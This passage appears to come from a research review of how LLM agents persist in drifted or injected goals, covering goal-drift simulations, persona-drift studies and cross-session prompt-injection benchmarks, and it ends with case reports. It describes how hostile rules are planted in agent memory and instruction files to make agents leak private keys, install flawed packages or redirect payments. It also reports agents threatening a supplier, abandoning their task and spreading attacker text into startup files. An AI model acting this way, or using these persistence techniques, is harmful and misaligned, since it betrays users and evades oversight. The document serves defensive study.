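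This failure to sell is a weaker form of persistence than new purchases of the wrong stocks, and it may come partly from the agent's uncertainty about what it is allowed to do. In one ordinary goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B identified two old holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues had already added a sentence to the system prompt telling agents to reinvest existing holdings as well as new money. In the inherited pressure runs, this sentence helped GPT-5 mini recover fully but made little difference for most other models.

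### When the assigned goal changes

The inherited transcripts came from another model, but Menon and colleagues also tested agents on their own histories. In the goal-reversal test, an agent spent 15 quarters maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions, without adding a message about the change, and the agent continued for ten more quarters.

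The transcript now contained an instruction to minimise emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which the agent had apparently done the opposite. This resembles the transcript of a hijacked agent. The agent chose these actions itself, so the setup avoids the problem of histories written by an experimenter or another model.

Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept to the old goal. In one run, Sonnet kept ranking stocks by growth and planned to put its whole budget into two oil companies. With thinking on, Sonnet usually switched. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell its high-emission stocks. The GPT models switched reliably, and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. Agents nearly always followed one goal or the other completely, so the researchers counted a switch if the average score over the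 last ten quarters meant that a large majority of the money was in low-emission stocks.

The difference between the two versions of Sonnet fits the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which thinking kept models from repeating the errors in their history. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did not need thinking to switch.

The test does not show how much of the failure to switch came from the agent's own actions. Messages during the last ten quarters also favored the old goal by arguing for profit. The test had no comparison run in which the same model pursued low emissions under that pressure from the start, or after 15 neutral quarters. A model that had stopped attending to the system prompt would also miss the change and might infer its goal from the transcript, in which case both forgetting and the transcript would contribute to the failure.

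How consistently a model followed the system prompt did not predict whether it would switch goals in the reversal test. In a separate test, the system prompt asked for profit and the user's next message asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time, and Qwen3-235B did so the next most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off usually followed the user. Yet Gemini switched goals reliably in the reversal test and Qwen did not. Teaching a model which instructions take priority may therefore not be enough to stop its past actions from influencing what it does next.

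### A hospital queue and the number of runs

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. News reports, complaints and patient deaths put pressure on the agent to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs.

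Most newer models resisted 45 steps of this pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking did not. Models recovered from an inherited transcript more easily here than in the trading simulation. When they inherited a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. When the inherited transcript included a goal switch, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover fully.

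The influence of a bad history therefore depends on the task. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which offers more tools and possible actions. The models' values may also affect the result, since an agent that drifts in the hospital simulation starts treating the sickest patients first. Neither simulation separates a model's preference for the rival goal from its tendency to continue what it has been doing.

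The researchers ran few trials, with ten random seeds for each trading experiment and five for each hospital experiment. A model that recovered in all five hospital runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 45%. The researchers ran the tests between December 2025 and early February 2026, so the results do not cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested for cheating.

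### Instructions that fade in conversation

Studies of persona drift use conversations rather than agents with tools, but some look more directly at forgetting. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or be joyful. To test one copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a standard question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the tested copy's instruction.

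Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less as each one went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never received and could only infer from the other chatbot's messages. Those messages influenced the model's behaviour in a way that forgetting alone can't explain. The attacker's email could go on influencing the invoice assistant in much the same way.

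Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the instruction's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply when the next turn began. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen gradually as the conversation grew, with a 100-token instruction getting 10% at 1,000 tokens and 2.5% at 4,000.

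The researchers explain this with a simplified mathematical model. In it, text that the chatbot generates stays within the narrow range of internal representations established by its instruction, while text from outside widens that range and weakens the instruction's influence. If this also holds for agents, the emails and web pages they read would cause most of the fading, and their own messages would cause little.

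To test the link between attention and drift, Li and colleagues raised the instruction's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instruction better but answered general-knowledge questions less accurately. Repeating the instruction before the user's messages also worked, and did better in later turns. These results show that giving an instruction more weight can reduce drift, but not that the loss of attention caused the drift, which the researchers present as a hypothesis.

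### Invented details that become part of the record

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, suggest how a chatbot's own words could change its character. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions from a psychological study of how people become close. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, each agent filled in questionnaires on topics such as personality, relationships and emotions. The researchers then counted how many of 40 scales showed no statistically significant change.

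Smaller models were generally steadier. In Llama 3.1, 23 scales stayed steady with 8 billion parameters, 6 with 70 billion and 7 with 405 billion. The count fell from 27 in the smaller Mixtral model to 19 in the larger one, and from 20 to 16 in the two Qwen 2 models. In GPT-4o, only 5 scales stayed steady.

Choi and colleagues think larger models drift more because they invent details about their lives and then treat those details as facts. Small models more often replied that they were AI systems or explained the topic in general terms. Giving the agents a written persona did not reliably help. With a persona, GPT-4o kept 2 or 6 scales steady, depending on the kind of persona, while the largest Llama model improved to 10 or 16 steady scales.

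Under this explanation, the changes would reinforce themselves, because a memory invented in an early answer would shape later answers. But the researchers did not remove the invented details from the conversations to see whether the models became steadier. Both agents in a conversation were also the same model, so each read similar inventions from its partner. The number of scales that changed does not show how large the changes were, or whether they grew, levelled off or reversed between measurements.

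### Early guesses that models do not abandon

A model can also get stuck on an answer it gave before it had all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models did an average of 39% worse than when they received the full instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they performed at about 95% of their full-instruction level, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

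Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. The models' best results fell by 16%, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and kept relying on it after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

The loss appeared quickly and grew little with more turns. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable as soon as the user split the instruction in two, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. An early mistake can therefore have a lasting effect without that effect growing stronger over time. The models did about as well as usual when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, a task in which new text doesn't require them to revise earlier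 work.

Laban and Hayashi then tested whether restating the instruction would help. In one version, the user repeated every piece in a final message and the model tried again. In another, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One per turn, then a full restatement | Earlier pieces repeated every turn |
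|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final restatement recovered about half of the loss. Forgetting can't easily explain the other half, because the model had just read the complete instruction. The remaining difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong attempts. The restatement also gave the model an extra try, which may account for some of the improvement.

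This separates missing instructions from the effect of the conversation, but it does not separate the model's wrong answers from the user's scattered messages. Removing only the model's answers would separate those two. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Huang et al., 2026) found that leaving out all of an assistant's earlier replies sometimes does not reduce the quality of the conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability, and report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduces the loss. The conversation record could still influence the model under this explanation, since a model that misreads the first message will write its misreading into the conversation.

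### Drift that levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift went up and down around a roughly constant level over about eight to ten turns. If each departure had made the next one larger, drift should have accelerated, at least until it reached a ceiling. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The researchers measured drift as how far a model's next-token predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1.

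They then fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

Here Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. A negative b means high values of Dₜ tend to fall and low values to rise, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force pulling the model back towards a stable level. That level is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8.

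Adding Dₜ to both sides gives a more useful form for self-reinforcement:

Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b) × Dₜ

If drift at one turn raised drift at the next, 1 + b would be above zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was about −0.05. The predicted divergence at the next turn would be 15.0 after a divergence of 10 and 14.5 after a divergence of 20, so the current value barely helps predict the next one. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1 + b was −0.43, so a high value tended to be followed by a lower one.

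This is evidence against self-reinforcing drift in that task, but only weak evidence that something restores the goal. If the divergence at each turn varied independently and randomly around a fixed level, b would be −1, because an unusually high value would usually fall at the next turn even though nothing had corrected the model. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit.

The choice of measure also limits the result. A model that follows its instructions but writes in a different style from GPT-4.1 can show high divergence as early as the first turn, and this could hide a slow drift away from its instructions. A hijack may also behave differently from a change of tone, because forwarding a document is a definite act that can have lasting consequences.

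### Drift measured inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona drift from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. For each model, they subtracted the average across the characters from the average for its normal behaviour. A reply's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close the model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

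The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual role when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. Drift therefore depended heavily on the subject, and a long conversation alone was not enough to cause it.

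Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If each message had pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should have predicted the change much better.

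On this account, an ordinary request should bring the model back towards its usual role. But the simulated users responded to what the model had said, so a strange reply could prompt a strange message, which would prompt another strange reply. The model's earlier replies could so indirectly influence its next one, even if the latest message seemed to explain it fully.

In another test, the researchers asked the model to play a character and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the model's usual role, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The instruction to play the character stayed in the context and may have caused both the shift in role and the harmful reply, so this doesn't show that the first reply influenced the second. Intervening on the activations gives better evidence that distance from the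 usual role matters. When the researchers stopped the activations from moving too far from that role, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

### Forgetting, the record and a hijacked agent

Most measurements of drift can't separate forgetting the original instruction from the influence of the growing record, because the instruction gets further away as the record grows. This applies to the basic results of Li, Choi and Dongre and their colleagues, and to the conversations on the Assistant Axis. Tests that change only one of these factors are more informative. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's work with filler, and Laban and Hayashi restated the instruction after a failed conversation. In both cases, something in the earlier exchange had an effect that the instruction's distance or absence didn't explain, although neither test isolated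 the effect of the model's own words and actions.

The simulations may overstate how strongly an agent would stick to an injected goal. In the goal-switching test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the first goal, so its earlier actions were legitimate and its main difficulty was stopping at the right time. In the reversal test, the first goal was also legitimate until the researchers changed the prompt. The invoice assistant never had its user's permission to forward documents, so it has a clearer reason to stop.

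They may also understate it. The stakeholders at Apex Capital only argued for the rival goal, but an injected instruction specifies exactly what the agent should do and may be worded as if it came from someone with authority. The trading agents also got new money and a new decision every quarter, which gave them regular chances to reconsider. An assistant working through a folder of documents may have no such chance until it finishes.

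## Attack studies: following an injected instruction over steps and sessions

The trading and hospital agents drifted without reading any instruction from an attacker. Attack studies include such an instruction, so they are closer to the invoice assistant's situation, but most record only whether the attack succeeded at some point in a run. Better evidence on how long an injected goal lasts comes from studies that end one conversation, start another and check whether the goal comes back.

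### One score for a whole run

AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, hides hostile text in the results of tool calls. As Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bad Memory*, the benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds and how much the agent's work on the user's task suffers. If the invoice assistant forwards a document and also files the invoice, both the attacker and the user get what they wanted. The scores don't show which the assistant did first, how many more documents it could have forwarded, or whether it told the user. An agent that followed the injected instruction and then returned to the user's task can get the same scores as one that finished the task first.

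*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer attacks, with 644 cases in 28 simulated workplaces and websites. The attacker is a language model that writes each new hostile message or page based on what the agent has done. A judge then compares the agent's actions with the tool calls the hostile task requires. The tested agents were highly susceptible.

A hostile task in AgentLAB can take several tool calls, so a success can mean that the agent kept acting for the attacker. But the attacker also kept supplying new hostile text, so a success doesn't show whether the first compliant step led to the others or each new message produced one more. One type of attack, which builds on the goal-drift experiments by Arike and colleagues, spreads small nudges through product descriptions and search results to turn a shopping agent away from low prices. This pressure also continues throughout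 the run.

To measure how long an injected goal persists, researchers would have to stop the attack after the agent's first compliant step, then record every later chance to comply and what the agent did each time.

### Three links between sessions

A session is one conversation and starts with an empty transcript, so an injected goal can reach the next session only through files, memory and settings stored outside the context. Security researchers compare this to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and later runs it in other visitors' browsers.

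Three things have to happen. The instruction has to enter storage, a later session has to load it into the context, and the agent has to act on it. The chance of all three is:

P(stored) × P(loaded, if stored) × P(acted on, if loaded)

Xie and colleagues measured each link with five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance systems. They ran 486 cases three times each. The attacker's request came in the first session. The second session began with an ordinary task, and the agent carried over only what it had saved. The table shows the results for shopping.

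| Model | Stored | Loaded, if stored | Acted on, if loaded | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37% | 93% | 100% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 85% | 88% | 51% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 94% | 77% | 62% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 74% | 40% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 99% | 69% | 66% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B had fairly similar overall rates but failed at different stages. GLM-5.1 seldom stored the request but always acted on it once a later session had loaded it. That 100% rate may reflect which requests got that far, since the ones GLM-5.1 agreed to store may have been those it considered harmless. It therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.1 would obey anything it found in storage. The same kind of selection made the invented invoice logs misleading.

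Across all three systems, the models stored 77% of the requests, loaded 86% of those and acted on 65% of the ones they loaded. Most failures to store were refusals, and most failures to load happened because the agent never searched its memory. Stored text reached the context every time if the program loaded it automatically, but about half the time if the agent had to look it up.

Success also depended heavily on the attacker's aim. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time when they tried to plant a false fact, 36% when they tried to change an action, and 7% when they tried to change the agent's preferences. By this measure, a false note about a supplier's bank details would be more dangerous to the invoice assistant's user than a note asking it to favour that supplier.

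### Getting hostile text into storage

Gadgil and colleagues had much less success with the first link. They tested Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, coding agents that read standing instructions from files in the user's workspace. In early trials, outside content rarely made either agent overwrite these files, though the researchers give no rate. They suggest that the agents treat such files as more privileged than other text. For their main experiments, they planted the hostile rules directly in the files, as might happen if a user copied a configuration from an online forum.

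Other studies made storage easier. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention from the material it read. If the agent didn't store the rule, the program repeated the request once. Agents stored 75% to 92% of the rules hidden in outside material. In a later test with a single request, Claude Code stored 50% when running GPT-5 and 40% when running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

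*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a program writes to memory also affects how many hostile instructions are stored. When the program saved the text directly, 97% to 100% of them entered memory, compared with 61% to 64% when it summarised the text first. Every instruction that remained in the summary changed what the agent did later.

The studies don't necessarily conflict, because a personal memory is meant to collect notes and preferences, while a standing instruction file has more authority. The invoice assistant comes across the email during another task, and nobody has asked it to save anything. It is therefore probably less likely to store the instruction than the agents in studies where the task or the attacker directly asked them to.

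### What later sessions do with a stored rule

One example in MemHarmBench closely resembles the invoice task. An imported note wrongly names the attacker's company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and the agent saves this as a rule. The researchers remove the note and start a new session, in which the user asks for a routine expense summary. The agent's summary still names the attacker's company.

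The benchmark has 288 cases, 192 of which hide the rule in outside material. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on Claude Code and on OpenClaw, a personal agent, each with two models. The table covers the cases with hidden rules, and its last column is the product of the first two rates.

| Agent and model | Rule stored | Followed later, if stored | Stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
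| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83% | 75% | 63% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 59% | 49% |

A smaller test confirms that the hostile text caused most of this behaviour. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 made the choice the attacker wanted in 2.5% of cases after viewing a clean web page image, and in 40% after viewing one that contained a hostile rule.

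In 56% of the MemHarmBench cases with a stored rule, the agent in the later session followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that the judge, another language model, considered abnormal. Because these agents served both goals, they had no need to return to the user's task. A user who checked only that the summary was complete would see nothing wrong.

Agents followed injected rules much less often when the rules displaced the user's task. Wang and colleagues compared a rule that changed the top choice in a ranking with one that replaced the ranking with an unrelated summary. With GPT-5, OpenClaw followed the first rule in 45% of cases and the second in 5%. Claude Code followed the first in 35% and the second in 2.5%. Agents also stored the second rule much less often, which explains part of the gap. An injected goal that fits within the user's task therefore seems more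 likely to last than one that competes with it.

An injected goal can also carry over to a later session even if the agent did not act on it earlier. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied web agents that reuse records of past tasks. The agent read hostile text on one website, and the record of that visit then appeared in its context during a task on another site. In the four models they checked, the agent acted on the text during the first task in fewer than 1% of cases. During the second task, GPT-5-mini did so in up to 32.5% of about 280 cases and GPT-5.2 in up to 23.4%. Both figures assume that the hostile text had already entered the record.

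GPT-5-mini's rate was highest when the researchers made the website unreliable by dropping clicks and scrambling typed text. The same instruction succeeded in 3.6% of runs on a normal site. Zou and colleagues conclude that struggling agents are easier to manipulate. But the faults also raised the average number of steps from 7.7 to 17.7, and the researchers counted a success if the agent complied at any step. If the chance per step had stayed constant, the longer runs alone would have raised the rate to about 8%. The faults also made this particular instruction more relevant to the agent's situation, so they may not make agents more obedient in general.

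### Agents that notice the rule

In experiments by Gadgil and colleagues, some agents recognised a planted rule as an attack but responded in different ways. The researchers tested three rules: add code that exposes the user's private key, install a software package with known security flaws, and recommend a particular credit card. They ran ten trials of each rule with four models.

Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the private-key rule, but it left the rule in the file in all ten trials of a three-session test. When it noticed the credit-card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the rule. It deleted that rule on its own in one trial out of ten, compared with four for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 removed the private-key rule in every trial and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both replaced it with a security rule they wrote.

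An agent can therefore refuse an instruction without removing it. Opus ignored the private-key rule but left it in place, so a weaker model working in the same folder might obey it the next day. Opus would score as completely safe in these trials if a benchmark measured only behaviour, but as one of the worst if it measured only whether the text survived.

GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it didn't identify the rule about the package as hostile either. In one case it copied the rule into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session, so the attacker's text would enter later contexts more reliably.

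An obvious attack may also make an agent more suspicious of a subtler one. Opus installed the flawed package in seven of ten first sessions, but in none of the ten sessions that followed one with the private-key rule. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that resisting the first rule made Opus more suspicious. But the sessions shared only files, and the private-key rule was still in the workspace. A simpler explanation is that Opus distrusted the second rule because it could see the first.

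### When the same rule returns

Gadgil and colleagues also tested whether a rule gained strength between sessions. Each trial had three sessions, with files carried over from one to the next. The first and last sessions had tasks that could trigger the rule, and the middle one was unrelated. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule in the first and last sessions, again over ten trials.

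| Model | Expose the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 80%, then 10% | 10%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 70%, then 90% | 0%, then 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 40%, then 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 80%, then 10% | 100%, then 90% |

Rates rose in two of the twelve comparisons, fell in six and stayed at zero in four. Some rates fell for reasons other than recovery. Haiku and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped installing the package because it was already installed, and GPT-5.2 stopped exposing the key after the rule had disappeared from its files.

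Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% looks most like a goal that strengthens. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent's earlier work. Haiku wrote the hostile code into a program file in the first session, then found that file in the last session and treated the code as normal practice. If this explanation is right, the agent's own act made the next one more likely, though through a file rather than the transcript.

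The numbers don't support this explanation well. Haiku complied in six of the ten first sessions and all ten last sessions. The whole rise comes from the four trials in which it hadn't complied at first, and unless the scoring missed something, those trials contained no hostile code from an earlier session for Haiku to find. The other six did contain such code, but they couldn't show an increase because Haiku had already complied in the first session. Chance alone may explain the difference, since Haiku complied eight, eight and six times in three other sets of ten first sessions with the same rule.

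A larger version of this experiment could settle the point by editing the file before the last session. Some runs would start that session with the hostile code in the program and others with the same program without it, and the planted rule would be present in all of them.

### Whether stored goals fade

If an agent's own actions sustain a goal, the goal should weaken when the agent has no chance to act on it. Wang and colleagues put zero, two or four unrelated sessions between the storage of the rule and the task that could trigger it. They ran 120 cases on Claude Code with each of two models.

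| Unrelated sessions | GPT-5, rule stored | GPT-5, rule followed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule stored | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42 | 48 | 30 |
| 2 | 56 | 39 | 44 | 27 |
| 4 | 52 | 36 | 40 | 24 |

The number of agents that followed the rule fell slightly, roughly in proportion to the number that still had it in memory. At every distance, the number of GPT-5 agents that followed the rule was about 70% of the number that still had it. The simplest reading is that some agents lost the rule, while those that kept it were about as likely to obey as before. Even this small decline is uncertain, because with each model nine cases changed from following the rule to not following it and three changed the other way, which could easily happen by chance.

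In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that a goal an agent had written to its own memory could still lead to action after 100 unrelated sessions.

### What "self-reinforcing" means in these studies

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call self-reinforcing on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash, averaging three runs of each experiment. In one design, the agent's memory held only its most recent text. The agent completed three rounds of tasks that led it to a hostile page, then 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Ordinary hostile text dropped out of memory as new text arrived, but the text from their attack was still there in every round (reported as 100% retention).

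This figure measures whether the text was present, not whether the agent obeyed it. The text stayed in memory because the agent kept fetching new copies. Each copy led the agent to obey, which led it to fetch another. This loop can make a goal last indefinitely, but it does not make the tenth compliant step more likely than the second. It also depends on the hostile text, not on the agent's record of its own actions. An experimenter could remove the loop's effect by keeping the text in the context regardless of what the agent did.

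Yang and colleagues also tested a searchable memory, where copies of the hostile text did accumulate. By the end, the memory held about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. But the researchers had first run 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the hostile page, so their accumulation isn't evidence that one compliant act led to more and more others. The study reports success as a running average over the later rounds, which would also hide a gradual change between rounds.

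Much of the attack's success seems to have depended on the agent saving the exact wording of the injected instruction. The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent saved its raw history, but in about 15% or less when it saved its own reflections or condensed lessons instead.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of stored text from the effect of the agent's record of its earlier choices. They planted a preference for a risky tool in the memory of agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gave the agents various ordinary tasks. In one condition, the conversation continued from task to task, so the agent could see its earlier choices. In the other, the researchers cleared the conversation before each task and left only the memory.

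The agents used the risky tool 97% to 100% of the time when the conversation continued, and 100% of the time when the researchers cleared it. They never used the tool when their memory held harmless notes. In a separate test that also cleared the conversation, the effect lasted more than 30 rounds. When users corrected an agent but left its memory in place, the agent went back to using the risky tool on later tasks.

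Stored text can therefore sustain a goal without a transcript of the agent's earlier compliance. Such a transcript might still have an influence, but it couldn't raise a success rate that was already 100%. A second attack, which made agents use tools in an unsafe order, succeeded only 53% to 69% of the time. A transcript of earlier violations could have raised that rate, but Xu and colleagues ran this attack only with the conversation cleared.

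## Case reports from long-running and deployed agents

Case reports describe agents that kept a false belief or an attacker's goal while playing a game, running a simulated business or working as a commercial assistant. These reports can establish that this happens but not how often, because people write up the most striking failures. They also rarely identify the cause, because nobody reran the same agent with part of its transcript changed.

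The two longest cases involve no attacker. In both, the agent persisted in its own mistake despite evidence that could have corrected it.

### An item that did not exist

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the program replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries further. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and looked for errors.

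At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings the guard a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player has to bring an item called Tea instead, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro several times became convinced that it needed the Tea, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. It must have handed over a drink eventually, since it reached much later parts of the game.

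Google attributes such fixations partly to the agent's goal list and partly to the second copy of Gemini, which was supposed to catch them. In the worst form, which the report calls context poisoning, false information about the game spreads through the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo. The agent then repeats the false information and pursues impossible goals. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move.

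Summaries can make a mistake harder to correct because they may keep a conclusion and drop the evidence for it. If the invoice assistant's program summarised its transcript as "forwarding documents that the supplier needs", the summary would keep the injected goal without mentioning the hostile email it came from. A reviewer that read only the summary could not tell where the goal came from.

But the agent may have kept looking for the Tea for reasons other than the summaries. The idea came from the model's training, and the guard kept blocking the way, so the agent could have formed the idea again at each encounter, even with an empty transcript. For a second run, the model was instructed to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It then avoided several mistakes that came from other Pokémon games. This supports training as the source of the mistakes, but it doesn't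 show what prolonged them, because the instruction was there from the start.

The number of hours spent is also weak evidence of a fault by itself. The same agent spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon to beat an opponent who had defeated it, and the plan worked. It spent four hours trying to escape a spot where the program's slow button presses had trapped it, until it thought of flying to another town. Long games require an agent to keep pursuing a goal through many failures, but unlike these efforts, the search for the Tea could never succeed.

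### A delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and sent a helper agent to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Many breakdowns began with the same small error. On the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. When the helper reported having nothing to stock, the agent could have waited for the delivery email or checked the inventory again. The table shows what four agents did instead.

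| Model | Mistaken belief | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The business had failed | Announced its closure, reported the daily fee to the FBI as theft, then refused to continue | Never returned to work; the run ended at message 1,076 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier had taken the money and sent nothing | Emailed the supplier every day with growing threats | Still making demands at message 1,460; the fees used up its money |
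| o3-mini | The order had arrived | Looked for someone to fix the problem, then wrote out tool calls as ordinary text | Made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The business had failed | Stopped doing useful work by message 245 | Noticed an email's date at message 1,081, restocked and made sales |

Haiku's emails look most like a case of a goal strengthening. Its first threats gave the supplier 30 days' notice of legal action, and later ones eventually gave one second. Haiku may have been continuing the pattern in its own emails, each more extreme than the last. But its situation was also getting worse, and every day without sales gave it another reason to complain. By message 1,460 it was complaining of 77 consecutive days of fees. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could replace the earlier threats with polite enquiries,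 leave the fees and the empty machine as they were, and see what Haiku wrote next.

The agents' limited memory gives some evidence about how the mistaken beliefs persisted. Each model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so the original confirmation email may have dropped out during the longer breakdowns. The agent's later messages would then have been the main record of what had supposedly happened. The agents could also save notes outside this window and read them back, which could have reintroduced a mistake. This is less likely for Sonnet, because Backlund and Petersson found that it wrote long daily summaries but never retrieved them.

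The program may also have prolonged some breakdowns. Whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the program sent it a message to continue its mission. Sonnet responded with another refusal, and o3-mini with another nearly identical sentence saying it would advance to the next day. The message did not support the agents' mistaken beliefs, but their histories filled with copies of the same exchange, and language models tend to continue such repetition.

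A full memory does not seem to have triggered the breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled and the date of the last sale was only 0.17. However, the last sale can come well after the mistake that caused the breakdown.

An agent can recover even after hundreds of messages about its own failure, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It had already seen the supplier's email that corrected its mistake, but it recovered only when it noticed that the email was sent after its failed attempt to restock. Backlund and Petersson describe such recoveries as rare, but five runs per model are too few to estimate a rate, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

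A false belief can also end quickly. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several agents sharing a chat. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a reader's comment on its blog, and 12 minutes later Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the comment was on its own blog. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment, failed to find it and reported the mistake 13 minutes after making it. The older Sonnet in the vending machine test also had evidence against its belief, since the daily fee showed that the business was still open. But it interpreted the fee as a crime and treated that as further reason to believe the business had closed.

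*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes detecting such breakdowns automatically by measuring how varied an agent's tool calls are within a sliding window. Applying a detector like this to every run, rather than to selected transcripts, could show how often breakdowns happen and when they start, but not whether the agent's own record caused them.

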